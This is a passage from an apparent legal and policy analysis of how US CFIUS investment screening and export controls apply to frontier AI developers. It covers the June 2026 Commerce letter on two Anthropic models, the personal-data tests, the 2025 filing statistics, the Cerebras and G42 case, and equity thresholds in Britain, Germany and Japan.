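BIS can also control a technology without listing it. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about two of its Claude models. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations because it was good at finding security flaws, and Fable 5 was a version for the general public with safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter reportedly followed a warning from an American company that researchers had found a way around the safeguards.

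The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days.

Whether such a letter makes a model a critical technology depends on the legal ground behind it, and Commerce cited two.

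One ground was a regulation on exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It lets BIS send a company an "is informed" letter, saying that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* distinguishes this from putting the models on the control list. On this ground alone, the letter would therefore not have made the models critical technologies.

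The other ground was section 1758, which the CFIUS definition names separately. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the government's concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" that American national security depends on, which echoes the language of that section. The CFIUS definition covers any such technology controlled under section 1758, even if it has no entry on the Commerce Control List. The statute allows interim controls, including by notice to a person that an export needs a licence. On a literal reading, a letter to one company could therefore be enough to meet the definition.

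But section 1758 is for technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic controls had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). Unless the government had already identified these models, or a class of technology that includes them, it is hard to see how the letter was a valid control under section 1758.

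There is also a dispute about whether Commerce could restrict access to the models at all. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. *Harvard Law Review* makes a similar point about Fable, whose users get answers to their prompts but never see the weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on a huge number of such answers, a method known as distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing, since the export rules don't treat ordinary compiled software as source code just because someone might laboriously reverse engineer it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never need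 to decide the question.

In June the answer made little difference to CFIUS because entry 4E091 was still in the regulations. If the two models were above its threshold, they were probably already critical technologies. The answer would matter more now that the entry has been removed.

| Period | Were the weights of a large closed model a critical technology? |
|---|---|
| Before 13 January 2025 | No entry covered model weights as such |
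| 13 January 2025 to 12 May 2025 | Yes, under entry 4E091 |
| 13 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Probably, though Commerce had said it would not enforce the entry |
| 12 to 30 June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only | Possibly on a further ground, the letter citing section 1758 |
| Since 19 November 2026 | No, unless another control applies |

If Commerce sent a similar letter to another developer next month, a foreign fund that had just agreed to buy 3% of that developer with an observer seat might then be making a covered investment and not know it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government does not normally publish these letters. The public learned the terms of the Anthropic letter because Bloomberg obtained it and printed it four days later.

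Commerce could also act more openly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS might identify the technical features that worry it and put models that have them in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list. BIS controls items in that category for regional stability, so frontier models would become critical technologies again.

### Sensitive personal data

With 4E091 gone, personal data is the likeliest reason for a frontier developer to be a TID US business. Under the definition that the Treasury adopted in 2020, the data must be identifiable, meaning that someone could use it to trace a particular person. It must also fall into one of ten categories:

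- data that could reveal financial distress
- consumer credit reports
- applications for health, life and certain other insurance
- physical, mental or psychological health
- private messages between users of a service built mainly for communication
- location data from phones, vehicles or wearable devices
- biometric data such as face, voice and fingerprint templates
- data for making government identity cards
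- the security clearance status of government personnel
- applications for security clearances or positions of public trust

Even then, the data counts only if the company has held or collected data in these categories on more than one million people at some point in the past twelve months, aims to do so as an integral part of its main products, or tailors its products to US national security agencies or their staff. Identifiable genetic test results count even if the company meets none of these conditions.

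A general-purpose chatbot will usually pass the million-person threshold on health data alone. People ask chatbots about symptoms, medicines and depression, often from an account linked to their name or email address. A service with 100 million identifiable users would pass if slightly more than 1% of them mentioned a health problem in a year. Questions about debts might also count as data on financial distress. The category for private messages is a poor fit, because it covers messages between users and a chatbot conversation has only one person in it.

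Changes in how developers check their users could make the data easier to trace to individuals. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the June controls to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to identify foreign users. Nationality isn't one of the ten categories, but it can help identify who wrote a conversation.

A developer that sells to the government may meet the test without having a million users. If it adapts a model for the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, it meets the condition about national security customers, and even a small amount of identifiable health data would then be enough.

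The developer most likely to fall outside the test is one that has trained a very capable model but not released a product, so it has no users or chat logs. It could have the most dangerous weights in the country and still not be a TID US business. Its training data may contain personal details copied from the web, and the exclusion for public records such as court files would cover only some of them, but it would take some work to establish whether the details are identifiable and numerous enough to meet the test.

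The reason a developer qualifies also affects which investments CFIUS can review. If it qualifies only because of personal data:

- A board or observer seat still makes an investment covered.
- A say in decisions counts only if the decisions concern the data. Advising on how long to keep chat logs would count, but advising on when to release a model generally would not.
- Access to the weights does not count as access to technical information, since the weights are neither a critical technology nor listed infrastructure.

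So a foreign fund could now buy 3% of a chatbot company and receive a full copy of its best model, and this would probably not be a covered investment if the fund had no board rights and no say over user data. That seems backwards for a test that Congress designed to protect technology, because the investment would be covered if the fund got an observer seat and never saw any code.

### Data centres and other infrastructure

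Infrastructure is the narrowest route by which the US test could reach a frontier AI developer. An appendix to the Treasury's rules lists kinds of infrastructure and what a company must do with each to be covered, such as own, operate or supply it. The list includes certain large internet networks, undersea cables, parts of the electricity system, major ports and some pipelines, but not AI models. Data centres are covered only if they are where an undersea cable comes ashore, which excludes most sites where developers train models.

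A developer could still qualify through a side business, for example by owning a power plant that forms part of the main electricity grid. An investor's access to technical information about the plant would then count, but access to technical information about the model would not.

### What CFIUS officials said about AI in 2026

Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS, said at a conference in Washington in June that AI was "top of mind" for the committee (MLex, 2026). He said AI is hard to consider on its own because companies are building it into almost every product. He asked whether developers in fields such as biotechnology were training models on personal data that someone could misuse. He was also concerned about data centres and about what AI could do in combination with other technologies, such as hypersonic weapons.

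In the same article Mark Skerry, a Simpson Thacher lawyer who advises companies on CFIUS, said that the committee was looking hardest at AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own. He was giving his impression as a practitioner rather than stating official policy.

Pilkerton's remarks suggest what the committee will worry about once it has a case, but they don't extend its power to take one. He named data centres as a concern, but the infrastructure list doesn't cover non-controlling foreign stakes in most data centre companies. Personal data is the only concern he named that the legal definition clearly covers.

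### Why a special share needs its own definition

A veto trigger that refers to "critical technologies as defined in the CFIUS rules" could lapse without any change to the company's charter. If an AI developer had issued a special share with this trigger in February 2025, the government could have vetoed giving an investor access to the weights of its largest closed models. A BIS rule about renting chips would have ended that veto on 19 November 2026, unless some other control applied, even though nobody had decided that the weights no longer needed protection.

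The opposite risk should worry the company more, because Commerce is part of the same government that would hold the share. If the trigger followed the control list, the government could widen its own veto by adding an entry, without asking the company or its other shareholders. If the trigger also followed section 1758, a confidential letter might be enough. Investors would have to price in the chance that the government would gain a veto over their deal after they signed it but before it closed.

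The charter should therefore define what the share protects. A frontier developer's model weights are an obvious start. The dispute over the June letter is a reason to specify whether "access" means holding a copy of the weights or merely using the model as a paying customer, since a veto over paid use would cover every subscriber.

A definition in the charter gets out of date. If it protected only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it might miss a later model that reached the same ability with less computing. BIS tried to keep 4E091 current by tying it to the best published model, but a company can't always tell how much computing it would take to match a rival's model, so BIS had to offer to check for companies that were unsure. A charter could instead describe the protected models by their role, such as the most capable ones the company has trained, and let the company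 and the government update the description together. It could also use the 2025 wording of 4E091 as a minimum, so that later changes to the control list wouldn't expand or narrow the veto.

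## What has the test done in practice?

Parties file a few hundred deals with CFIUS each year, but the committee does not publish how many are covered investments. The effect of the 2018 test is easier to see in deal terms. Some investors now take a small stake and give up the board seat, observer seat and technical information that would bring the deal under review.

### The 2025 figures

In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS counted 207 notices and 140 declarations. A notice is the full filing that starts a 45-day review. A declaration is a short form, which the committee must answer within 30 days.

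| Filing | What happened | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | CFIUS cleared the deal | 92 |
| Declaration | CFIUS asked for a full notice | 36 |
| Declaration | CFIUS could not reach a conclusion | 11 |
| Declaration | The parties withdrew it | 1 |
| Notice | CFIUS opened an investigation | 114 |
| Notice | The parties withdrew it and filed again | 51 |
| Notice | CFIUS cleared the deal under a mitigation agreement | 15 |
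| Notice | The parties withdrew it and abandoned the deal | 10 |
| Notice | The President made a decision | 2 |

The rows for notices leave out ordinary clearances, and they overlap because nearly all withdrawals happened during an investigation. The totals also overstate the number of deals, since a deal that the parties withdraw and refile counts twice. Refilings made up 25% of notices in 2025, up from 18% in 2023, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). In most cases, CFIUS had told the parties that their deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's conditions.

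Seven of the ten abandoned deals failed over national security and three for commercial reasons. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) reports that the number of filings is stable but bad outcomes are more common. Presidents made four decisions in 2024 and 2025, after none in the previous three years. Both 2025 cases ended with an order to give up an American business, which suggests they were acquisitions rather than small stakes with an observer seat.

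None of these figures separates covered investments from deals that gave the investor control. The closest available figure for covered investments is the 51 declarations that the parties said they had to file. But the filing duty also applies to some control deals and doesn't apply to every covered investment, so the number of covered investments could be higher or lower. CFIUS also counted 166 filings about critical technology companies, which likewise include both kinds of deal. Chinese investors, who were Congress's main concern, appeared in only eight of those filings, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report to Congress*.

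The committee has not received more full notices, with 237 in 2017 and 207 in 2025, although opponents of FIRRMA had warned that the law would overload it. The growth came from the short declarations, and total filings peaked at 440 in 2022. The modest caseload doesn't show that the test works, because foreign investors may have stopped investing or given up the rights that lead to review, or they may be failing to report deals.

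### What happened to venture investment

Chinese investors did pull back from American start-ups, and Fiona Paine's *Not on Terra Firma* (2025) tries to measure how much of this was due to FIRRMA. The pilot programme of November 2018 covered 27 industries, so Paine compared start-ups in those industries with start-ups in others, before and after the reform. Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025), in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*, give the main results:

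- Chinese venture firms funded about 39% fewer start-ups in the covered industries, relative to the others.
- The total number of start-ups that received venture funding in the covered industries fell by 10%.
- US venture firms that had previously invested alongside Chinese ones cut their American investments by about 29%, relative to their investments abroad.

The 10% fall is surprisingly large, because Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10% of funding rounds in these industries. Losing 39% of their deals would directly eliminate roughly 4% of rounds, even if nobody replaced the money. Paine argues that US venture firms had relied on their Chinese partners, especially for access to the Chinese market, and invested less without them. Biotech start-ups with Chinese investors, for instance, had been 22% more likely to register drug trials in China.

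The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to FIRRMA. Brody's *Chinese Investments in US Startups Drop Amid Wider Scrutiny of Tech Deals* cites figures from the research firm Rhodium Group showing that Chinese investment in US start-ups peaked in early 2018 and began to fall in May, three months before the President signed FIRRMA and six months before the pilot began. Investors may have anticipated the law, because the bill had been before Congress since November 2017, or reacted to the wider dispute between the two governments. Paine's comparison removes anything that affected all industries equally, but the dispute probably did the most damage in sensitive technology, where the pilot applied. If investors moved money from covered industries to the others, the comparison would also exaggerate the loss. The review by Paine and colleagues gives neither a sample size nor a margin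 of error for these results.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of the access test, because the pilot introduced the test and a duty to file in the same industries at the same time. Some of the 39% may reflect investors' dislike of filing. A special share would also combine the two, because a company that needs the government's consent always has to ask for it.

There is also some older evidence about the control test. *Shielding or Stifling* (2025) looks at deals that CFIUS blocked from 2008 to 2017 and compares entrepreneurial firms' patenting before and after news of the first blocked deal in their sector. It finds 18.26% fewer patented innovations in the affected sectors, an effect that lasted about three years. The method assumes that the news came as a surprise, which is plausible because CFIUS works in secret. An access test would probably have a smaller effect, because losing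 an observer seat does not remove a way for founders and early investors to sell, as a blocked acquisition does.

Such losses are worth accepting only if leaked technology would do enough harm, which nobody can measure well. Paine and colleagues describe an economic model by Akcigit and colleagues (2024), in which higher barriers to foreign corporate investors could be worthwhile if the leaks harmed national security by the equivalent of 2.3% of GDP. If the harm is more modest, lowering the barriers is the better policy in the model.

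### Giving up the rights

An investor that wants to avoid review can buy ordinary shares and waive every right on the access test's list. While the pilot was running, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Structuring Cross-Border Venture Investments Under the CFIUS Pilot Program* advised US technology companies to consider whether they could structure a foreign financing to fall outside CFIUS's authority. Brody, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes Chinese-backed funds that restructured their investments, cut them back or closed their US offices. Nobody has published a count of waivers of these rights, and a deal that stays outside review usually leaves no record at CFIUS.

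Investors also limit their stakes, even though the access test sets no percentage. Heifetz and Grotto (2025), in *CFIUS and America First Investment*, write that investors now commonly stay below 10%, which they call a relevant threshold for CFIUS. The likely reason is the older control test, which exempts purely passive purchases of up to 10% of the votes. An investor that holds 9% and has no special rights is therefore unlikely to trigger either test.

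The waiver has drawbacks for the start-up. Venture investors usually bring advice and contacts as well as money, and an investor that can't hear about the technology is less able to help with it. It is also less able to notice managers' mistakes, so it may pay less for its shares.

### Cerebras and G42

Cerebras, a Californian AI chip designer, changed the terms of a foreign investment in this way in 2024. The investor was G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi that also provided more than 80% of Cerebras's revenue. American lawmakers had worried about G42's links to China. According to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025), G42 had to cut ties with the Chinese company Huawei and sign a security agreement with the US government to get clearance for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft.

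Cerebras submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), in June 2024 as it prepared to list its shares on the stock market, and disclosed its dealings with CFIUS in September. NBC Miami reported from the prospectus that G42 had agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares by 15 April 2025. The two companies had voluntarily notified CFIUS of a sale of voting shares. They then changed the agreement to give G42 non-voting shares, and withdrew the notice because they believed CFIUS had no jurisdiction over non-voting securities.

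The access test requires equity but not votes, so non-voting shares can qualify if they come with any of the listed rights. Removing the votes makes control harder to establish, but G42 hardly needed votes to have influence. A customer that provides four-fifths of a company's revenue will be listened to on prices, delivery dates and product design even if it owns no shares.

In March 2025, Reuters' *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) cited five unnamed sources who said the CFIUS review was still holding up the listing despite the change. According to CP24, the companies had amended their filing rather than withdrawn it, so it is unclear whether CFIUS was working from a filing or on its own initiative. On 31 March Cerebras said it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie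 Ahead of IPO* (2025). CFIUS must by law keep its cases confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the non-voting shares satisfied it or it asked for more.

Cerebras still took another year to list. It withdrew its registration in October 2025, days after closing a $1.1 billion private funding round, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025) reported. By December it no longer listed G42 as an investor, though G42 was still its biggest customer, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). Cerebras then filed for a new listing and submitted its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 11 May 2026. Its shares began trading later that week and rose almost 70% on the first day.

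CFIUS was probably not the only cause of the delay. Fortune's *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that investors in 2024 had also worried about Cerebras's dependence on a few customers. That dependence continued, because G42 kept buying Cerebras's chips after it gave up voting rights and then disappeared from the list of shareholders.

### Does a waiver remove the risk?

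There is decent evidence that foreign stakes transfer technology abroad. Akcigit and colleagues, who also presented their research in a note for the Federal Reserve (2024), studied foreign companies that invested in US start-ups between 1976 and 2015. After such an investment, patenting in the start-up's field rose in the investor's home country, and the investor became more likely to cite the start-up's patents. Investments by Chinese companies had two to three times the average effect. The investments may not have caused all of this, because a company is more likely to invest in a field where it already plans to do research.

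The Federal Reserve note mentions observer seats as one way investors might learn from start-ups. If so, an investor that gives up its seat should learn less, and Paine has some evidence that investors did learn less after FIRRMA. Before the reform, US and Chinese biotech start-ups that worked on similar treatments and shared a Chinese investor tended to make progress together. Afterwards the link weakened, and the Chinese start-ups fell further behind. This is the best support for the view that waivers reduce the risk, but it comes from a single industry, and the same pattern could appear if Chinese investors had lost interest in their American companies.

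Sceptics reply that investors often gain influence by providing money, whatever formal rights they hold. Paine and colleagues describe Kateeva, an American company that made equipment for printing OLED screens. It needed more capital than American venture firms wanted to provide, and in 2016 it raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including two large display manufacturers. In 2019 it took on convertible debt from a Chinese finance group, a deal that consolidated control among its Chinese investors. The founders and senior engineers began to leave, and manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China. Paine and colleagues don't say which formal rights the investors held in 2016, but a company with no other source of capital would have struggled to refuse them information.

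Another complaint is that the investors are hidden. The Washington Examiner's *Made in America, funded by China* (2026) argues that the Chinese company Tencent has put money into the US economy as an undisclosed limited partner. The worry is reasonable, but a limited partner can supply money to a fund without learning anything about the companies the fund invests in.

How much a waiver achieves therefore depends on whether the company is able to refuse the investor. An investor with no right to a briefing can still ask for one, and a founder who needs that investor for the next funding round, or for most of the company's sales, will find it much harder to refuse than a founder with several other backers. Cerebras depended on an investor in this way, at least in 2024.

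Waivers can also leave informal contact less supervised than a formal seat would. If an investor keeps its observer seat and CFIUS reviews the deal, the committee can impose conditions. In 2025 these included restrictions on communication between the company and the investor, independent audits, and US government approval for any increase in the investor's ownership or rights. An investor that gives up the seat and stays outside review faces none of these conditions, so nobody checks its informal contact with the founder, such as monthly calls.

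### Money first, rights later

Start-ups often need money before CFIUS finishes its review, so some investors took their shares first and their sensitive rights after clearance. The Treasury's May 2023 guidance on these "springing" rights ended the practice for deals that require a filing.

Under the guidance, investors can still stage deals where filing is voluntary, although CFIUS can review the deal at either stage. It is also hard to tell a delayed right from a new one. If an investor gets an observer seat a year after buying its shares, the two sides may have agreed on the seat from the start, or the company may have thought of it later. Only a seat agreed from the start would evade the filing rule, but the documents might look the same in both cases.

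The delays that make staging attractive have recently got worse. Lapses in government funding between October 2025 and April 2026 stopped the clock on active cases for more than 120 days in total. CFIUS reports that it cleared 67% of deals within the first review or assessment period in 2025, but Clifford Chance points out that this figure leaves out the days when the clock was stopped. A start-up with four months of cash can't wait out a shutdown as a large company can, so it may prefer an investor that asks for no rights at all.

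### Finding unreported deals

CFIUS looks for unreported deals in tips, media reports, classified reporting, commercial databases and referrals from other agencies. It identified thousands of possible cases in 2025 but pursued few of them. The 2024 figures in the table come from Thompson Hine's *Treasury Releases Annual CFIUS Report* (2025).

| Stage | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deals CFIUS investigated | 98 | 90 |
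| Official inquiries it opened | 76 | 62 |
| Filings it requested | 12 | 9 |

Most of the thousands may have been harmless, or outside CFIUS's power, and we can't tell from these numbers how many covered investments the committee missed. Access is also harder to find than a shareholding. PitchBook, a financial database that CFIUS uses for another part of its annual report, gives the percentage acquired in most deals. The committee does not list observer seats or information rights among the data it takes from PitchBook, and companies usually set both out in private agreements.

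Both presidential decisions in 2024 concerned deals that CFIUS had found through its search for unreported transactions. In one case, a member of the public had tipped off the committee about a foreign-owned cryptocurrency mine within a mile of a military base, according to White & Case's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report key takeaways*. Such a tip is unlikely when an investor starts receiving design files, because that is harder for outsiders to notice than a mine.

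Investors who don't file with CFIUS take a long-term risk. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes that CFIUS's power to call in a deal never expires. A review could therefore come years later, when the company wants to list its shares or sell itself. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it generally can't review it again, so cautious investors have a reason to file even when they don't have to.

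Penalties are still rare. In November 2024 the Treasury raised the maximum fines and strengthened CFIUS's power to demand information, as the committee noted in its report for that year. *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, counts five civil penalties and 79 compliance visits in 2024. In 2025 the committee made only 40 visits while monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions. It formally found two failures to make a mandatory filing that year, but its account of the year's enforcement mentions no fines. It is still investigating other possible failures to file that the parties reported themselves.

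### A faster route for known investors

The Known Investor Program, the Treasury's planned fast track, could make waivers less attractive. An investor that expects a quick answer from CFIUS has less reason to give up an observer seat, and if it keeps the seat, CFIUS can review the deal and set conditions. Gulf investors could benefit a lot if they qualify. Investors from the United Arab Emirates accounted for 61 notices from 2023 to 2025, almost as many as the 62 from Japan, though both figures include refilings.

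The programme also makes it more important to know who is behind an investor, because an investor with a good record would be a useful front for one without. ITIF, a Washington think tank, asked for measures against Chinese "false flagging" in its *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). The term presumably refers to Chinese-backed investors that disguise their backing.

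CFIUS can already reward a good record by waiving mandatory filing for an investor in which a foreign government has a substantial interest, though it granted no such waivers in 2025. To qualify, the investor must have cooperated with the committee in the past and must show that the government does not direct its investments.

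## How do equity thresholds compare, and how have governments combined the two?

An investor with 24% of a company's votes and no other rights can fall outside the US access test, and an investor with 2% and an observer seat can fall below almost any equity threshold. Most governments that screen investments use both kinds of test, but they combine them differently, and some combinations would suit a special share better than others.

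### What percentages do well

An investor's ownership percentage is easy to find and check. A private company keeps a register of its shareholders, and its lawyers update a table of who owns what before each funding round. In the United States, an investor that acquires more than 5% of a class of voting shares in a listed company generally must disclose it publicly, but no general rule requires an investor with 2% to disclose an observer seat.

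Percentages are also hard to dispute. Lawyers can disagree over whether a slide of test results is technical information, but not over whether a 12% stake exceeds a 10% threshold. This protects the company and its investors as well as the government, because an official who dislikes an investor with an 8% stake cannot decide that it has crossed the threshold.

An equity threshold also covers purchases on the stock market. An investor that buys listed shares through a broker signs no agreement with the company, so the government has no terms on board seats or information to review under an access test. The investor may still become the largest shareholder. With a threshold, the government learns of the investor before the investor asks for a board seat. A company would find that request hard to refuse from a shareholder with a fifth of the votes.

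### A percentage of what?

This simplicity depends on all shares being alike, and in start-ups they often aren't. Suppose a company has 90 million ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 million founder shares with ten votes each, for a total of 190 million votes. An investor with 19 million ordinary shares owns 19% of the shares but has only 10% of the votes. An investor with 5 million founder shares owns 5% of the shares but has 26% of the votes. If a charter refers only to "10% of the company", it is unclear whether that means shares or votes.

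A threshold based on voting power excludes non-voting shares. Under such a threshold, G42's planned $335 million investment in the chip designer Cerebras would have counted as zero once G42 switched to non-voting shares.

Convertible notes cause a similar problem. If an investor lends $2 billion on a note that converts into shares at a valuation of $10 billion before the new money, it holds 0% of the company today and will hold a sixth after conversion. The drafter can count notes as though they had already converted, but many notes convert at the price of a future funding round, so nobody knows the percentage yet. The access test works better here because it depends on the rights that come with the note rather than the number of shares.

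Profit interests may not count toward an equity threshold at all. A contract can pay an investor 30% of a company's profits without granting any shares or votes, though the company may depend on that investor as much as on any shareholder.

An investor's percentage can also change when the investor does nothing. If a company buys back and cancels 5% of its shares, an investor that held 9.5% now holds 10%. If the company issues new shares, an investor with 12% might fall to 9% and later buy enough shares to return to 12%. The charter has to specify whether either event requires consent.

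Investors can also split a stake. Three funds could buy 8% each and vote together, so a sensible rule adds up the holdings of investors that act in concert. But the government may find it as hard to prove that investors are acting in concert as to prove that technical information has leaked.

Careful drafting can at least partly solve all these problems, but it can't do much about small stakes that carry large rights, because only a threshold close to zero would cover them.

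### The 24% holder and the 2% observer

Suppose one investor buys shares on the stock market that carry 24% of a developer's votes, but gets no board seat or special rights. Another buys 2% in a private round and sends an observer to board meetings.

The access test covers only the observer, because ordinary votes don't count toward it. The 24% holder might still meet the older control test, which the Code of Federal Regulations extends to a "dominant minority" of the votes. A 24% stake could be dominant if thousands of small shareholders held the other 76%, but that is much less likely if the founders held 40%.

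A shareholder with 24% can have a lot of influence without controlling the company. Many shareholders don't vote, and if only 70% of the votes are cast, the 24% holder casts about 34% of them. In 2006 the British broadcaster BSkyB bought 17.9% of its rival ITV and got no board seat. The competition authorities found that the stake would let BSkyB influence ITV's policy, partly because BSkyB could probably block resolutions that needed a 75% majority, and the government ordered it to reduce its stake to below 7.5%.

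An investor with a 2% stake and a board observer seat has almost no effect on any vote, but it may regularly hear about release dates, security failures and research plans. A government needs to look at votes if it fears that a hostile owner will steer the company, and at access if it fears that secrets will leak.

The table compares a threshold of 10% of the votes with the US access test, leaving aside the control test. Errors are in bold.

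| Investor | 10% threshold | US access test |
|---|---|---|
| 24% of the votes, no seat or special rights | Covered | **Missed** |
| 2% with an observer seat | **Missed** | Covered |
| 12% held by an index fund that reads only the published accounts | **Covered needlessly** | Not covered |
| 2% with an observer at a board that discusses nothing sensitive | Not covered | **Covered needlessly** |
| 40% of the shares, all non-voting, no special rights | **Missed** | **Missed** |
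| The main customer, which owns no shares but receives the design files | **Missed** | **Missed** |

A charter that required consent whenever either test was met would cover the investors in the first two rows, but it would also cover the two harmless investors and still miss those in the last two rows.

### Percentages for filing in the United States

Under US law, CFIUS's power to review a deal depends on access and control, while some reporting requirements depend on percentages. Filing is usually voluntary, but the eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* section requires it in two situations, normally at least 30 days before the deal completes.

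In one situation, covered by the eCFR's *Substantial interest* section and the filing rule, the parties must file if an investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a TID US business and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in that investor. Holdings by the four excepted states do not count. CFIUS must also be able to review the deal, so a 25% stake that brings neither control nor access does not require a filing.

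The official examples show that a small change in ownership can determine whether the parties must file. A foreign government owns 75% of company B, which owns 51% of company A, which is buying 30% of an American business. Because B is A's parent, the rules treat B as owning all of A, so the government's interest in A is 75% and the parties must file. If B owns 49% of A instead, it is no longer A's parent. The government's interest is then 75% of 49%, or 36.75%, and the parties don't have to file. A state that wanted to avoid filing could therefore sell a few shares in a holding company and change little else.

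For investment funds, the 49% test applies only to ownership of the general partner, the firm that runs the fund. A sovereign wealth fund could supply nearly all of an investment fund's money without meeting the test, as long as it owned less than 49% of that firm.

The other situation involves critical technologies. The parties must generally file if the American company would need a licence to export its technology to an investor that gets control or makes a covered investment of any size. Under a definition reproduced by FindLaw, the same test applies to anyone with a voting interest of 25% or more in the investor. The 25% threshold can also apply up the ownership chain of a fund's general partner, according to a US Treasury Department summary. In one official example, the American company could export to the buyer's country without a licence, but the parties must file because a national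 of another country owns 25% of the buyer and exports to that country need a licence.

Now that the Commerce Department has taken model weights off the export control list, many frontier developers are probably TID US businesses only because of their users' personal data. For them, only the 25% and 49% thresholds can make filing compulsory. A foreign state's wealth fund could buy 24% of such a developer and take two board seats without anyone having to report the deal to CFIUS, though CFIUS could still review it.

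For a special share, the US design supports a veto triggered by access, with percentages deciding which deals the company must report in advance. The percentages would add little, though, because a special shareholder watches only one company and can handle reports of every deal that brings access, whereas CFIUS covers the whole economy and has to limit its caseload.

The duty to file depends on what counted as a critical technology when the parties signed, and a charter could use a similar cutoff. In one example from the filing rules, a foreign company agrees to buy 10% of an American business and appoint two directors, and the government adds one of the business's products to the US Munitions List before the deal completes. The parties don't have to file, but CFIUS may still be able to review the deal. A charter could go further and settle at signing whether the veto applies, so that investors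 would not face a new one halfway through a deal.

### Percentages with a safety net in Britain and Germany

Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, an investor in certain sensitive sectors must get clearance before its shares or votes rise above 25% or 50%, or reach 75%. It must also get clearance if its votes would let it pass or block any class of company resolution. Regulations made in 2021 listed 17 such sectors, including some uses of AI. A deal that needs clearance but goes ahead without it is void. The Act applies to British investors as well as foreign ones.

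The three figures come from British company law, where each marks a power that an investor gains. A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes can block a special resolution, one with more than 50% can pass an ordinary resolution, and one with 75% can pass a special resolution. The drafter of a special share could likewise base its percentages on the developer's own voting rules. If the developer's charter required two-thirds of the votes to approve a sale, the relevant threshold would be one-third, because an investor with more than that could block the sale.

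Below 25%, the government can still call in a deal that gives the investor "material influence" over the company's policy. There is no fixed minimum, and officials can consider board seats and other arrangements as well as votes. In May 2022 the government called in a deal that raised the telecoms company Altice's stake in BT from 12.1% to 18%, and cleared it three months later. Altice increased its stake to 24.5% in 2023, just below the level at which clearance becomes compulsory.

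The Act also has an access-based rule for assets, which the US test lacks. The government can call in a deal that lets someone use sensitive technology, even if they buy no shares. In July 2022 it blocked the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. CFIUS could not have reviewed that deal, because it was purely a licence.

Germany also starts from percentages, but its rules give more detail on the rights that can make up for a small stake. Under its Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance, investors from outside the EU and its free-trade partners must notify the economics ministry when they acquire 10% of the votes in a company in the most sensitive fields, such as critical infrastructure. The threshold is 20% for a list of other technologies, including certain uses of AI. In other fields, the ministry can review stakes of 25% or more. Further purchases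 can lead to a new review when the stake reaches a higher level, such as 40% or 50%.

Since 2021 the ministry has also been able to review a smaller stake if extra seats on the company's governing bodies, vetoes over strategic or staffing decisions, or information rights give the investor influence comparable to that of a stake at the threshold. The investor doesn't have to notify the ministry of such a deal, so the ministry has to find it itself.

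This works well when an investor buys 19% and negotiates two board seats to make up for falling just short of a 20% threshold. It works less well for a small shareholder, because nobody knows how many percentage points an observer seat is worth. An observer with 2% may learn a great deal but have far less influence than a 20% shareholder.

Both laws are precedents for giving a special share an equity threshold and a catch-all test for smaller stakes. The threshold would be easy to copy into a company's charter, but the catch-all test would not. A government screening the whole economy can use a vague phrase like "material influence" because it can publish guidance and build a record of cases. A single company would have no such record, so its investors would have to guess whether their deal needed consent. A charter could make the German list of seats, vetoes and information rights clearer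 by requiring consent for each right by itself, rather than comparing the rights with a larger stake, but that would be an access-based trigger.

### Exemptions for passive investors

Japan sets a very low percentage threshold but exempts investors that promise to stay passive. Since 2020, its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act has generally required foreign investors to notify the government before acquiring 1% or more of a listed company in a sensitive sector, down from 10% previously. For unlisted companies in these sectors, there is no minimum.

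A threshold of 1% would cover a lot of ordinary fund managers, so an investor in a listed company can skip the notification if it accepts three conditions:

- Neither it nor anyone closely connected with it joins the board.
- It does not propose to shareholders that the company sell or close the sensitive business.
- It does not seek access to the company's secret technology.

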